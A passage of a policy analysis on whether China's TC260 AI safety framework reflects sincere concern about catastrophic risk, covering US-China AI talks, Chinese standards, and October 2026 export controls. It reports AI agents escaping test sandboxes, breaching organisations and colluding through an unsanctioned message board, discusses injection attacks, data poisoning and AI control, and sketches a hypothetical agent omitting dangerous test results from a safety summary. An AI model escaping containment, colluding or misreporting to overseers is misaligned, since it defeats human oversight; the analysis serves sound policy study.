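American and European sceptics mostly doubt that China and the United States can reach an agreement, which is a separate question from whether Chinese concern is sincere. Several of them gave their reasons before the Washington summit. *AI Safety – Little Hope for a US-China Deal* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington.

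James Lewis makes the best argument for the diplomatic reading. He says that Xi wants recognition as America's peer and hopes to extract concessions from Trump "at minimal cost", and that China's past commitments haven't particularly come to fruition. Lewis was speaking about the summit in general, including trade and Taiwan. His point about past commitments is a good reason to distrust a Chinese promise about AI, but the framework makes no promise to other governments. It advises Chinese organisations, so the natural test is whether Chinese regulators follow it up.

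Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. He argues that the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is "protection of the Party". If Allison is right, Chinese leaders may be sincere about control, and the problem would be what they mean by it. That would support the repackaging reading, or the argument that the Party fears any power it can't direct, more than the idea that the framework is a performance for foreigners.

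Elly Rostoum saw little appetite on either side for work on cybersecurity, and noted that a deal from the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other was "pretty much gone". Her colleague Emily Otto was more hopeful. She thinks both countries share an interest in the control problem, because either one would scramble to stop an AI system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. This partly answers Lewis, since two governments can share that interest even if they expect each other to cheat.

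Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is a moderate sceptic. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title ends "Don't count them out either," struck the same balance.

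### The dialogue with the United States

If China wrote about catastrophic risk partly to strengthen its position in talks, its conduct in those talks should show what it wants. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Both are their countries' lead trade negotiators, and neither runs an agency that tests AI models. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

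Discussing AI safety in trade talks makes it easier to use as leverage, for instance against American limits on chip sales. It also guarantees that senior people attend. Either side could have preferred the arrangement for either reason, so it is weak evidence about China's motives.

*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese readout, Xi proposed at the summit that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and went on using its own term. This disagreement is a reason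 for caution about counting shared vocabulary as convergence.

The clearest account of what China wanted next came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects for November:

- Common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control.
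- Rules for reporting incidents such as a model's escape: which events to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report.
- A wider setting for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

TC260 has worked on classification and grading since 2024. An official who wanted to open the November talks with a Chinese draft could use version 3.0, which already has a risk list and five levels. This is better evidence of diplomatic use than the release date, because it links the framework's contents to something China wants from a negotiation. American negotiators who accepted the scheme would also accept grades that depend heavily on where people use a system, whereas American companies start from what a model can do.

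The item on incidents is evidence against the positioning view, because it would impose obligations on China. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a British test sandbox in August. If a Chinese laboratory saw one of its own models do something similar to an outside system, a strict rule would require Beijing to tell Washington quickly and accept some consequence if it didn't. A state that cared only about appearances would prefer a hotline with no duties attached. But Yuyuan Tantian is not the government, and it is easy to make a demand before the other side has agreed to anything.

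Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for informing each other. An outside observer could check the first step without access to the talks.

The preparations moved slowly. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and its spokesperson referred the question to the department responsible (Wallstreetcn). Foreign Minister Wang Yi sounded keener two weeks later, when he said the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there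 had been conversations "at a technical level" but he had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Bessent was more specific that month, and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump, who had opposed guardrails two months earlier, announced afterwards that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when anyone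 would negotiate them.

Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't start a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. A real limit would hold China back, because its army has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. An unwritten understanding that only one side has described would restrict China much less. Bessent's account is American evidence about what Xi said in private, and it fits concern and positioning about equally well.

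By 24 November, three days before the November round was due, the dialogue had produced a date, some technical exchanges and an agreement to create an incident channel, but no agreed definition of an incident and no shared tests. That day, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. TC260's framework is least demanding of Chinese companies on this subject, so an agreement on it would bind China to more than the framework does.

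## The case that it repackages cybersecurity and content control

The framework has much more detail on credentials, logs, labels and forbidden content than on what developers must do before release. If China and the United States negotiated over pre-release requirements, China's negotiators would find little in it to start from. The repackaging reading is based on this imbalance. On this reading, TC260 added passages on weapons and runaway AI to a network security manual and a content policy, and those passages add almost no new requirements.

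### Familiar authors and familiar remedies

Part of the case is that a cybersecurity committee, TC260, wrote the text for a regulator whose older job is policing online content. The same committee also produces the follow-up standards. According to SESEC, the national standard for grading AI risks is titled "Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". TC260 routinely puts that prefix on its standards, so the title shows only that a cybersecurity body wrote this one.

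Chinese security scholars sort AI risks in much the same way. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (2026), a paper in a Chinese engineering journal's section on cyberspace security, Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues divide the risks of language models into "inherent" and "application" security, the two groups TC260 used in 1.0. One co-author is Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. The paper grades the risks with an adapted version of DREAD, a scoring method for software flaws that covers damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the original five criteria measure how easily an attacker could find and use a flaw, so that method is a poor fit for a model that misbehaves without any attacker.

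The case also rests on which rules China has been willing to enforce. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with data privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

The third part of the case is that security companies could already supply many of the remedies. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 safety measures in 2.0, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities, keeping logs, watermarking outputs and restoring an earlier version when something goes wrong. For 3.0, CCTV News named safety testing, content identification and traceability as technical abilities to develop. The industry's representative in that report was Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, who wanted trade bodies to publish case studies, pass incident notices to customers and security vendors, and write joint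 standards. Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani newspaper, also presented 3.0 as a cybersecurity story about excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials.

### Four items that American lists lack

OhmyNews compares 3.0 with the risks under debate in the US Congress, which mostly concern how powerful a model is. The items it finds only on the Chinese side include four that are relevant to this reading: ideological security, cognitive warfare, supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls, and respect for national sovereignty.

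In Party usage, ideological security means protecting the official ideology against challenge. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 (2024) warned that AI-generated content could threaten ideological security, in the same sentence as threats to citizens' lives and property. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 still lists unlawful information that endangers ideological security.

Content control also turns up in entries that look purely technical. One entry in 3.0 covers injection attacks, in which someone plants malicious instructions in a model's input to get past its safeguards. Frontier developers worry about these attacks because the attacker might get help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. TC260 describes the result as the model producing illegal information (违法信息). That category would include bomb-making instructions, but under Chinese law it also includes attacks on the political system.

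TC260 also uses the word "alignment" in two senses. In the entry on unreliable safeguards, it means roughly what safety researchers mean by it. In the entry on training data, false or biased material disturbs the alignment of the model's values (价值观对齐) and may lead it to output illegal information. A company could largely satisfy the second entry with the political filters it already runs.

The Ministry of State Security has presented data poisoning, a technical risk in the framework, as a political one. Data poisoning means planting bad material where a model will learn from it or look it up, and TC260 treats it in 3.0 as a threat to accuracy and reliability. According to United Daily News's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, the ministry warned about the practice in April 2026 and named political and ideological security first among three kinds of harm, because hostile forces abroad could spread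 rumours that chatbots would then repeat. The ministry didn't write the framework, but its warning shows how easily officials could use one of its technical entries to justify content control.

The entry on cognitive warfare in version 1.0 covers fake news and doctored video, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' affairs, and social media bots that win "discourse power and agenda-setting power". Much of that would count as harmful manipulation under the EU code. If thousands of bots spread an invented story about a bank collapse, regulators in Brussels and Beijing would both object. They would disagree about some true information. If a chatbot gave a student in Chengdu an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the answer would break China's content rules, but a Western developer's safety policy wouldn't treat it as a risk because it doesn't manipulate the student.

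The export-control entry in version 1.0 listed chips, software and tools as at risk, and version 3.0 also lists services. TC260 files the entry under "inherent" risks, the group for flaws in the technology itself. A US refusal to license an export is not such a flaw, and it is hard to see why the entry belongs there except that the drafters wanted it in the document.

TC260 does not object to export controls in general. In 1.0, it told Chinese developers who supply models abroad to "comply with export control requirements". In October 2026, a month after 3.0 came out, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's own list of controlled technologies, many of them in AI, with 14 outright bans. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes that list as a set of dependencies China could use as weapons. So the entry expresses an old concern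 about China's exposure to American pressure, and the entries beside it don't make it a shared safety concern.

Sovereignty is the least straightforward of the four. OhmyNews found it in the appendix on trustworthy AI, together with a right not to be forced to take sides. That appendix first appeared in 2.0, where it put human control first. The opening statement of principles, however, no longer includes the promise in 1.0 to "safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests". The 3.0 statement otherwise follows most of the 1.0 wording, but adds a call for shared guidelines on catastrophic risk. National security remains in the first numbered principle. The committee had no need to replace the promise with that call if it was only restating state security policy, but it might have done so with foreign readers in mind.

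### How much of the list concerns catastrophe

The table sorts the 26 risks in 1.0 by main subject. Some could go in more than one row, so other sortings would also be reasonable.

| Main subject of the entry | Entries in 1.0 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, data and supply-chain security | 10 | 38% |
| Information content and public opinion | 5 | 19% |
| Reliability and fairness of models | 5 | 19% |
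| Accidents, crime and social effects | 4 | 15% |
| Weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control | 2 | 8% |

The first two rows are the older priorities, and they make up more than half the list. A more generous count of catastrophic risks would add AI-assisted hacking, help for terrorists and other criminals, and failures in sectors such as energy, bringing the total to five of 26 entries, or 19%.

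Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. Two of them, weapons knowledge and AI that escapes control, clearly concern catastrophic misuse or loss of control, or about 7%. Version 3.0 has 28 entries in its sections on models, algorithms, data, computing, agents, robots and cyberattacks. Three clearly belong in the same category, namely behaviour that deviates from expectations, the spread of attack abilities, and attacks that agents start by themselves. Including unreliable safeguards, outdated cyber defences and agents whose planning goes astray would bring the count to six. The remaining sections cover weapons and escape from human control, but also content, opinion and social risks, so a fair estimate for the whole list is about a tenth.

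These numbers show that most of the drafting effort went elsewhere, but they are a poor measure of priority. Version 3.0 gives robots four entries and escape from human control much less space, yet this does not mean that TC260 considers robots the greater danger.

A comparison with an American list also weakens the inference. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 profile of generative AI risks names twelve. One, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is plainly catastrophic, and another covers information security, including AI-assisted attacks. The others include false output, privacy, bias, copyright and environmental costs. Counting only the first gives a strict share of 8%, the same as in version 1.0 of China's framework. A low share is apparently normal for a government's general-purpose AI guidance. The developers' safety policies have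 far higher shares because they are meant to cover only severe risks.

### Influence without new law

In Geopolitechs' view, the yearly updates keep the CAC influential without new binding law. This is a bureaucratic version of the repackaging argument, in which the content of any one entry matters less than the fact that the CAC's committee publishes the list.

A document with no legal force can still give a regulator influence if companies need something from that regulator. A second OhmyNews commentary, *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, reports that the CAC uses the framework to classify risks in its security assessments and refers to it when companies register generative AI services. Products in a high-risk class, such as agents that can operate software tools, face a much stricter review than programs that only write text. If this is right, a change of category could delay a company's product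 the following month, even though no law has changed. Wen Yuheng more cautiously compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can use.

Standards are a slower way to carry out the Framework. Sheehan and Singer note that in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, the standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in force. The finished standards they mention concern content, which fits the repackaging reading well, although labels are also much easier to specify than a test for deception.

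The bureaucratic version of this argument explains the framework's yearly updates, its broad list of risks, and its early inclusion of dangers that no ministry was yet responsible for. If Beijing later wants a regulator for runaway AI, the agency that published the first official guidance on it will have a head start over the industry and science ministries. Geopolitechs also expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic regulation and leave international work to the new World AI Cooperation Organization. The cooperation principle in TC260's version 3.0 does name that organisation as a platform.

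But a wish for influence would explain almost any addition to the list. It explains why the list has an entry on runaway AI, though it does little to explain why the entry in 3.0 describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators. An agency that sincerely feared such models would also want authority over them, so the CAC's ambition is not evidence that its concern is insincere.

### What the old priorities look like alone

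Anyone who thinks the catastrophic passages merely restate state security policy can check them against a recent statement of that policy. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published one on 13 September 2026, the day before 3.0 came out, as am730's *國安部長陳一新：敵對勢力濫用AI發動輿論戰及認知戰* reported. His article listed six risks, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and bots against China's political system and ideology.
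- Models such as Anthropic's Mythos make cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic.
- Chinese users leak sensitive data by putting it into foreign AI products.
- Other countries use entity lists, technology controls and closed models to hold China back.
- AI develops faster than laws, ethics and institutions can adapt.
- AI changes the nature of warfare.

The first four have close counterparts in the framework. The overlap on the fourth is striking, since Chen and TC260 both treat American technology controls as an AI risk in their own right. These parallels are good evidence that the framework reflects the security state's priorities.

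However, none of Chen's six headings covers terrorists with AI-designed pathogens or systems that escape human control. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium noticed some discussion of existential risk in the essay, so he may have touched on these subjects elsewhere. TC260 had listed both risks for two years. If the committee had simply translated the security ministry's worries into the language of AI safety, its list would look more like Chen's. The strong version of the repackaging claim, that the catastrophic entries have no content of their own, therefore looks wrong.

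A weaker version of the case survives, in which the framework lists new risks but relies on old remedies. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, a blue book that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published in January 2026, gives this version some official support. The blue book says that AI safety differs from traditional network and data security because the risks take more varied forms, testing is harder, defences are still experimental and existing management mechanisms adapt poorly. The academy works under the industry ministry, which may gain if people stop seeing AI as the cyber regulator's natural territory, but it is still a Chinese state body agreeing with the sceptics that existing tools suit AI poorly.

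The other items on the list don't make its concern about catastrophic risks less sincere. The broader 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also covered everyday harms alongside loss of control, and nobody took this as a sign that its concern about loss of control was feigned. Several of the extra items that OhmyNews lists, such as carbon emissions and unequal access to AI, are common concerns in Western AI ethics. The Chinese list differs in including a smaller set of items that protect the state, but these don't change the catastrophic entries.

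### Old tools against a new danger

Ordinary security practice may also be the right response to part of the loss-of-control problem. Security engineers have long planned for dishonest employees with valid passwords. They give each account as little access as possible, separate systems from one another, record what everyone does and look for odd patterns. Like the access limits in the appendix on agents, these measures don't depend on knowing why an account is misbehaving. Some Western safety researchers take a similar approach, called "AI control", and design safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against its operators.

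Two incidents in 2026 support this. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations. METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Whatever the agents' motives were, isolation, a standard security measure, had failed in both cases. TC260 gives a similar explanation in the first box of Framework 3.0, where the models that escaped had exploited vulnerabilities or configuration defects in their surroundings.

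China has some practice at this kind of defence. Zerkalo reports national trials in which 251 teams from 151 organisations searched for vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and looked for suspicious activity by AI agents. The organisers presumably had hackers in mind, but a team that can spot a hijacked agent in a log has most of the skills it needs to spot an agent that disobeys its operators without being hacked.

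Content control overlaps less with preventing catastrophic misuse. Chinese companies already maintain lists of forbidden subjects and test whether their models refuse them, and they could easily add questions about pathogens to those lists. This would stop some crude attempts, but it would have the same gaps as country A's list of banned questions.

### A model that breaks no rule

The reply that existing tools can handle the new danger is weakest when a model deceives its overseers without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to read thousands of safety test results on its next model and summarize them for the people who decide whether to release it. In forty of the tests, the new model gave real help with a pathogen. The agent leaves those results out, perhaps because its training rewarded reports that let projects go ahead.

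Every control in the security manual works as designed. The agent used its own identity, opened only the files it was allowed to open and wrote only the report it was asked to write. A vulnerability scan finds nothing, and a content filter finds no forbidden words in the report. The log shows that the agent read all the results, including the forty, which would help investigators later but alerts nobody now. A person approved the report, as the rules for high-risk operations require, but she had only the report to judge by. Access controls check whether the agent may perform an action, and content filters check whether a text is permissible, but here an authorised action produced a permissible text that was misleading.

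The laboratory could catch it only by checking the report against something the agent doesn't control. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, or the laboratory could plant known bad results and see whether they appear in the summary. With better tools, researchers might look inside the model for signs that it registered the forty results and chose to omit them.

TC260 does have parts of this. Version 3.0 includes models that deceive their evaluators, a danger that neither network security nor content control can reliably detect. The third-party checks and spot checks that officials described for 3.0 could expose the false summary if the checkers rerun tests instead of reading the company's paperwork. Since 1.0, TC260 has also asked developers to keep improving their ability to explain a model's internal structure and reasoning. It presents this mainly as a way to trace errors and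 assign responsibility, and it sets no standard for how good the explanations must be. But the same research would help people detect a model that conceals what it knows.

The repackaging reading therefore fits the remedies much better than the risks. Even the routine tests that Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technology centre wants China to add would probably miss the false summary. Tests for contaminated data and backdoors might detect sabotage, but there was no sabotage in this case. Guardrail tests check whether a model refuses forbidden requests, and this agent received none.

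## What the Chinese state has done about the risks the framework names

Weak remedies in a guidance document would matter less if Chinese regulators had written stronger ones into standards and law. They have had two years to do it, and these are the main measures so far:

| Measure | Status | Weapons and other large-scale misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for labelling AI-generated content | In force in 2025 | No | No |
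| National standard for grading AI risks | TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Emergency-response guideline | Published September 2025 | Hacking advice only | No |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted October 2025 | No | No |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | None reported | Yes, in everyday operation |
| Mandatory standard for agent safety | In drafting in 2026 | Not known | Probably |
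| Export controls on AI | Proposed October 2026, with registration already in force | Cyberattacks | Partly |

The measures China completed in 2025 covered only content, data and ordinary security, apart from the line on hacking advice. China's rules first addressed loss of control in 2026, mainly in relation to AI agents.

### Standards and emergency drills

TC260 did include frontier risks in the map of future AI safety standards it drafted in January 2025, and Concordia AI made this one of the headlines of *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But the plan was not binding, and the committee first finished standards on labels and other current harms. A year later, TC260 had an AI safety working group, WG9, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, it was still unclear whether and when the group would update the map.

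The grading standard may or may not account for dangerous abilities. Its working title refers to AI applications, so a model's ability to help develop a pathogen would raise its grade only if the drafters count such abilities as part of a system's level of intelligence.

TC260 published the emergency-response guideline on 22 September 2025, a week after it had warned in version 2.0 of the framework about AI that leaps in intelligence and competes with people for control. The guideline includes neither risk. According to Concordia AI, it covers three kinds of incident: illegal or harmful content, data leaks and poisoning, and cyberattacks on AI systems. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the services or data involved, the business loss and the harm to society. TC260's example for the highest of the four levels is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.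 A mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level lower. The only example related to catastrophic misuse is listed under harmful content and involves AI that shares techniques for hacking or data theft.

If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke out of its test environment and reached a hospital's server, but the connection dropped before it did anything there, anyone worried about loss of control would want to know at once. Under the guideline, though, the escape would probably get the lowest grade, because no service stopped, no data leaked, the company lost no money and the public came to no harm. The laboratory might not even count it as an incident, since the guideline is for providers of AI services and the agent wasn't yet a service.

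If the agent had shut down the hospital's systems, the guideline would work much better. The harm would raise the incident's grade regardless of its cause, and companies would already have a response team, live monitoring of their models and a procedure for suspending the service. Concordia AI thinks these routines could later support responses to more extreme events, which seems right.

*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, notes that national measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either. Paul Triolo proposed a domestic reporting duty as the first step for an incident channel, and China may be closer to that step than the United States. But Beijing could learn that an AI had escaped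 and not tell other countries.

### Agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The word "operational" suggests an agent that misbehaves at work rather than a model that outwits its makers. In most cases such misbehaviour would count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

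TC260 also published a 90-page research report on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* counts 11 threats in it, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report recommends limiting what agents may do on their own and giving people ways to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about human control.

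The mandatory national standard may matter more than either document. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world. If its drafters borrow from the appendix on agents in version 3.0, parts of the framework will become compulsory, and companies will have to spend money on controls that also restrain an agent acting on its own reasoning. But a state that worried only about hijacked agents and stolen credentials would want nearly the same standard. The standard would therefore be fairly weak evidence of the state's motives unless it also required developers to test for behaviour that arises without an intruder, such as deceiving an evaluator.

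### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

In October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, supplying data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. It gives developers no new duties, because it is in the chapter on support and promotion, which covers what the state will do. According to Concordia AI, it doesn't directly address even AI-assisted cyberattacks, which is odd for a cybersecurity law.

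China has no general AI law. Several scholars have published model versions, and Concordia AI covered expert drafts again in October 2026. Zhang Linghan, one of the best-known drafters, has argued in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the work hasn't stalled. According to Concordia AI's summary, she thinks AI requires updates to many laws, such as the road traffic law for driver-assistance systems, more than one new statute passed in a hurry. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, sounded more eager at a United Nations meeting in August 2026. According to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, he said that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, but such research can take years.

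Zhang and Zhou Hui, who led the other main model law, also co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with people from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They explain that Chinese rules apply to providers of AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They approve of this because it helps innovation, but suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, whose open release could lead to extreme misuse. The exemptions therefore cover the two cases that TC260's grading also handles badly: a dangerous model still in the laboratory and one that anybody can download.

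Unlike the United States, China requires a check before AI models are released to its public as a service. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes how developers must first register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a battery of tests. Chan thinks Chinese rules aim mainly at political and social risks.

The CAC could probably add dangerous-capability tests to its registration tests without new legislation. A proper trial with novices would be slow and expensive, but question sets on weapons and cyberattacks already exist in China, and companies are used to being tested. No published account of the registration process describes a capability result that would keep a model off the market. This is better evidence that the state is not strongly concerned than the omission of these risks from the Cybersecurity Law, because so little prevents the CAC from adding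 the tests.

### The export controls of October 2026

The trade authorities, of all people, have come closest to a capability threshold. The commerce and science ministries' draft additions to the export-control list, dated 16 October 2026, include 23 on AI. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

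- Developers used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is in the global top ten on some public measure, which could be performance, safety or simply how often people use it.

By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four released models had more than two trillion parameters. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same computing threshold, as does California's law on frontier models, and the Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice. So here Chinese regulators did adopt a foreign threshold, though Washington had also used it for an export rule of its own, since rescinded.

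Size and rank are only rough guides to danger, but a separate entry covers dangerous capabilities directly. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, writes that the draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates at producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. The law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), adds that the entry covers technologies that meet specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

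This rule has most of the features of an if-then commitment: stated abilities, a measurable level and a fixed consequence. It also weakens one excuse for the gaps in TC260's standards, since some officials in Beijing evidently think that escaping a sandbox can be measured. But the only consequence is that the technology stays in China. The rule would let a company there keep improving an agent that reliably copied itself out of test environments. Under METR's template, such a threshold would also put duties on the company at home. An export control addresses the fear that the wrong people will get hold of a system, but does little about dangers from the system itself.

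National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and for gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The ministries listed these techniques under biomedicine rather than AI. None of the AI entries that Colville and Akin describe covers a model that could help a novice carry out the same techniques, although a large enough model would need a licence because of its size.

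The Commerce Ministry gave reasons for the draft AI export controls that resemble TC260's. Its spokesperson cited preventing misuse by non-state actors and keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Indian Express opinion column *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* doubts that safety explains the draft. It points out that the list also includes chip designs and computing clusters, which carry no misuse risk, that the same package covers solar technology, and that foreigners could still use the restricted models as an online service. Online access would keep them dependent on a Chinese provider, whereas having a copy of the weights would not.

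The column's argument is convincing for the package as a whole but less so for the cyber entry. Banning the export of self-copying attack software protects no obvious market. The most likely motive is fear that someone would use the software against China, which is a sincere worry about catastrophic misuse.

The draft export controls are most lenient on open releases, where concern about misuse by strangers ought to be strongest. They exclude technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports would qualify for streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. The title of Concordia AI's 29 October brief described the controls as "not the end of open weight". Before the draft appeared, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argued that Beijing has the power to limit open releases, so the absence of limits suggests that officials aren't worried enough to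 use it. Automatic licences would change this only slightly, by giving the ministry a record of each release and a way it could restrict releases later.

Other bodies may go further. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says Beijing may sort such models into tiers. If the top tier required tests for dangerous capabilities before release, it would close the largest gap in the Chinese rules.

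Only the registration requirement is in force so far. It has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration was still unsettled.

### How high the danger ranks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority, released a new version of its AI safety benchmark in February 2026. Concordia AI reports that the benchmark's new "frontier safety" section covers deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous domains. The low rank is a judgement about timing more than a dismissal of the risk. An institution can consistently believe that a danger is some way off and that it should learn to measure it now, and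 many Western researchers would say the same.

Weapons seem to rank lower still outside TC260. The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but mentions AI only in connection with chemical ones. The white paper has a large foreign readership, so Beijing would probably have raised AI and pathogens there if it had chiefly wanted to impress foreigners with its alarm. The white paper also comes from the part of the state that negotiates weapons treaties, which suggests that the alarm is not shared across the government. The simplest explanation is that TC260's drafters know the subject better than the diplomats do.

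On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five security challenges from AI. Concordia AI titled its next brief "China’s AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The title is fair on loss of control, since Wang spoke of frontier models that bypass sandboxes and get into outside production systems, but it needs a qualification on biology. In Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang says that AI has lowered the barriers to entry in biology and genetics and could therefore lead to more violations of research ethics. As in version 1.0 of the framework, the concern includes amateurs who can suddenly do advanced biology, but the feared result is unethical research rather than an epidemic. That is an understandable first concern in the country where He Jiankui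 announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

The same list of five included "technological hegemony", by which Wang meant foreign export controls. TC260's framework also lists export restrictions as a risk.

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view, but it doesn't call for a slowdown. Chan's account is still probably the safer guide to where policymakers will put their effort. He thinks that they, like the companies, consider runaway self-improvement a long way off because China has less computing power, and that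 they care more about supply chains and getting AI into use across the economy.

### Who could test a frontier model for the state

A capability threshold only works if someone can measure the capability and someone can act on the result. In China these are different organisations. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on China's dialogue with Washington, Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

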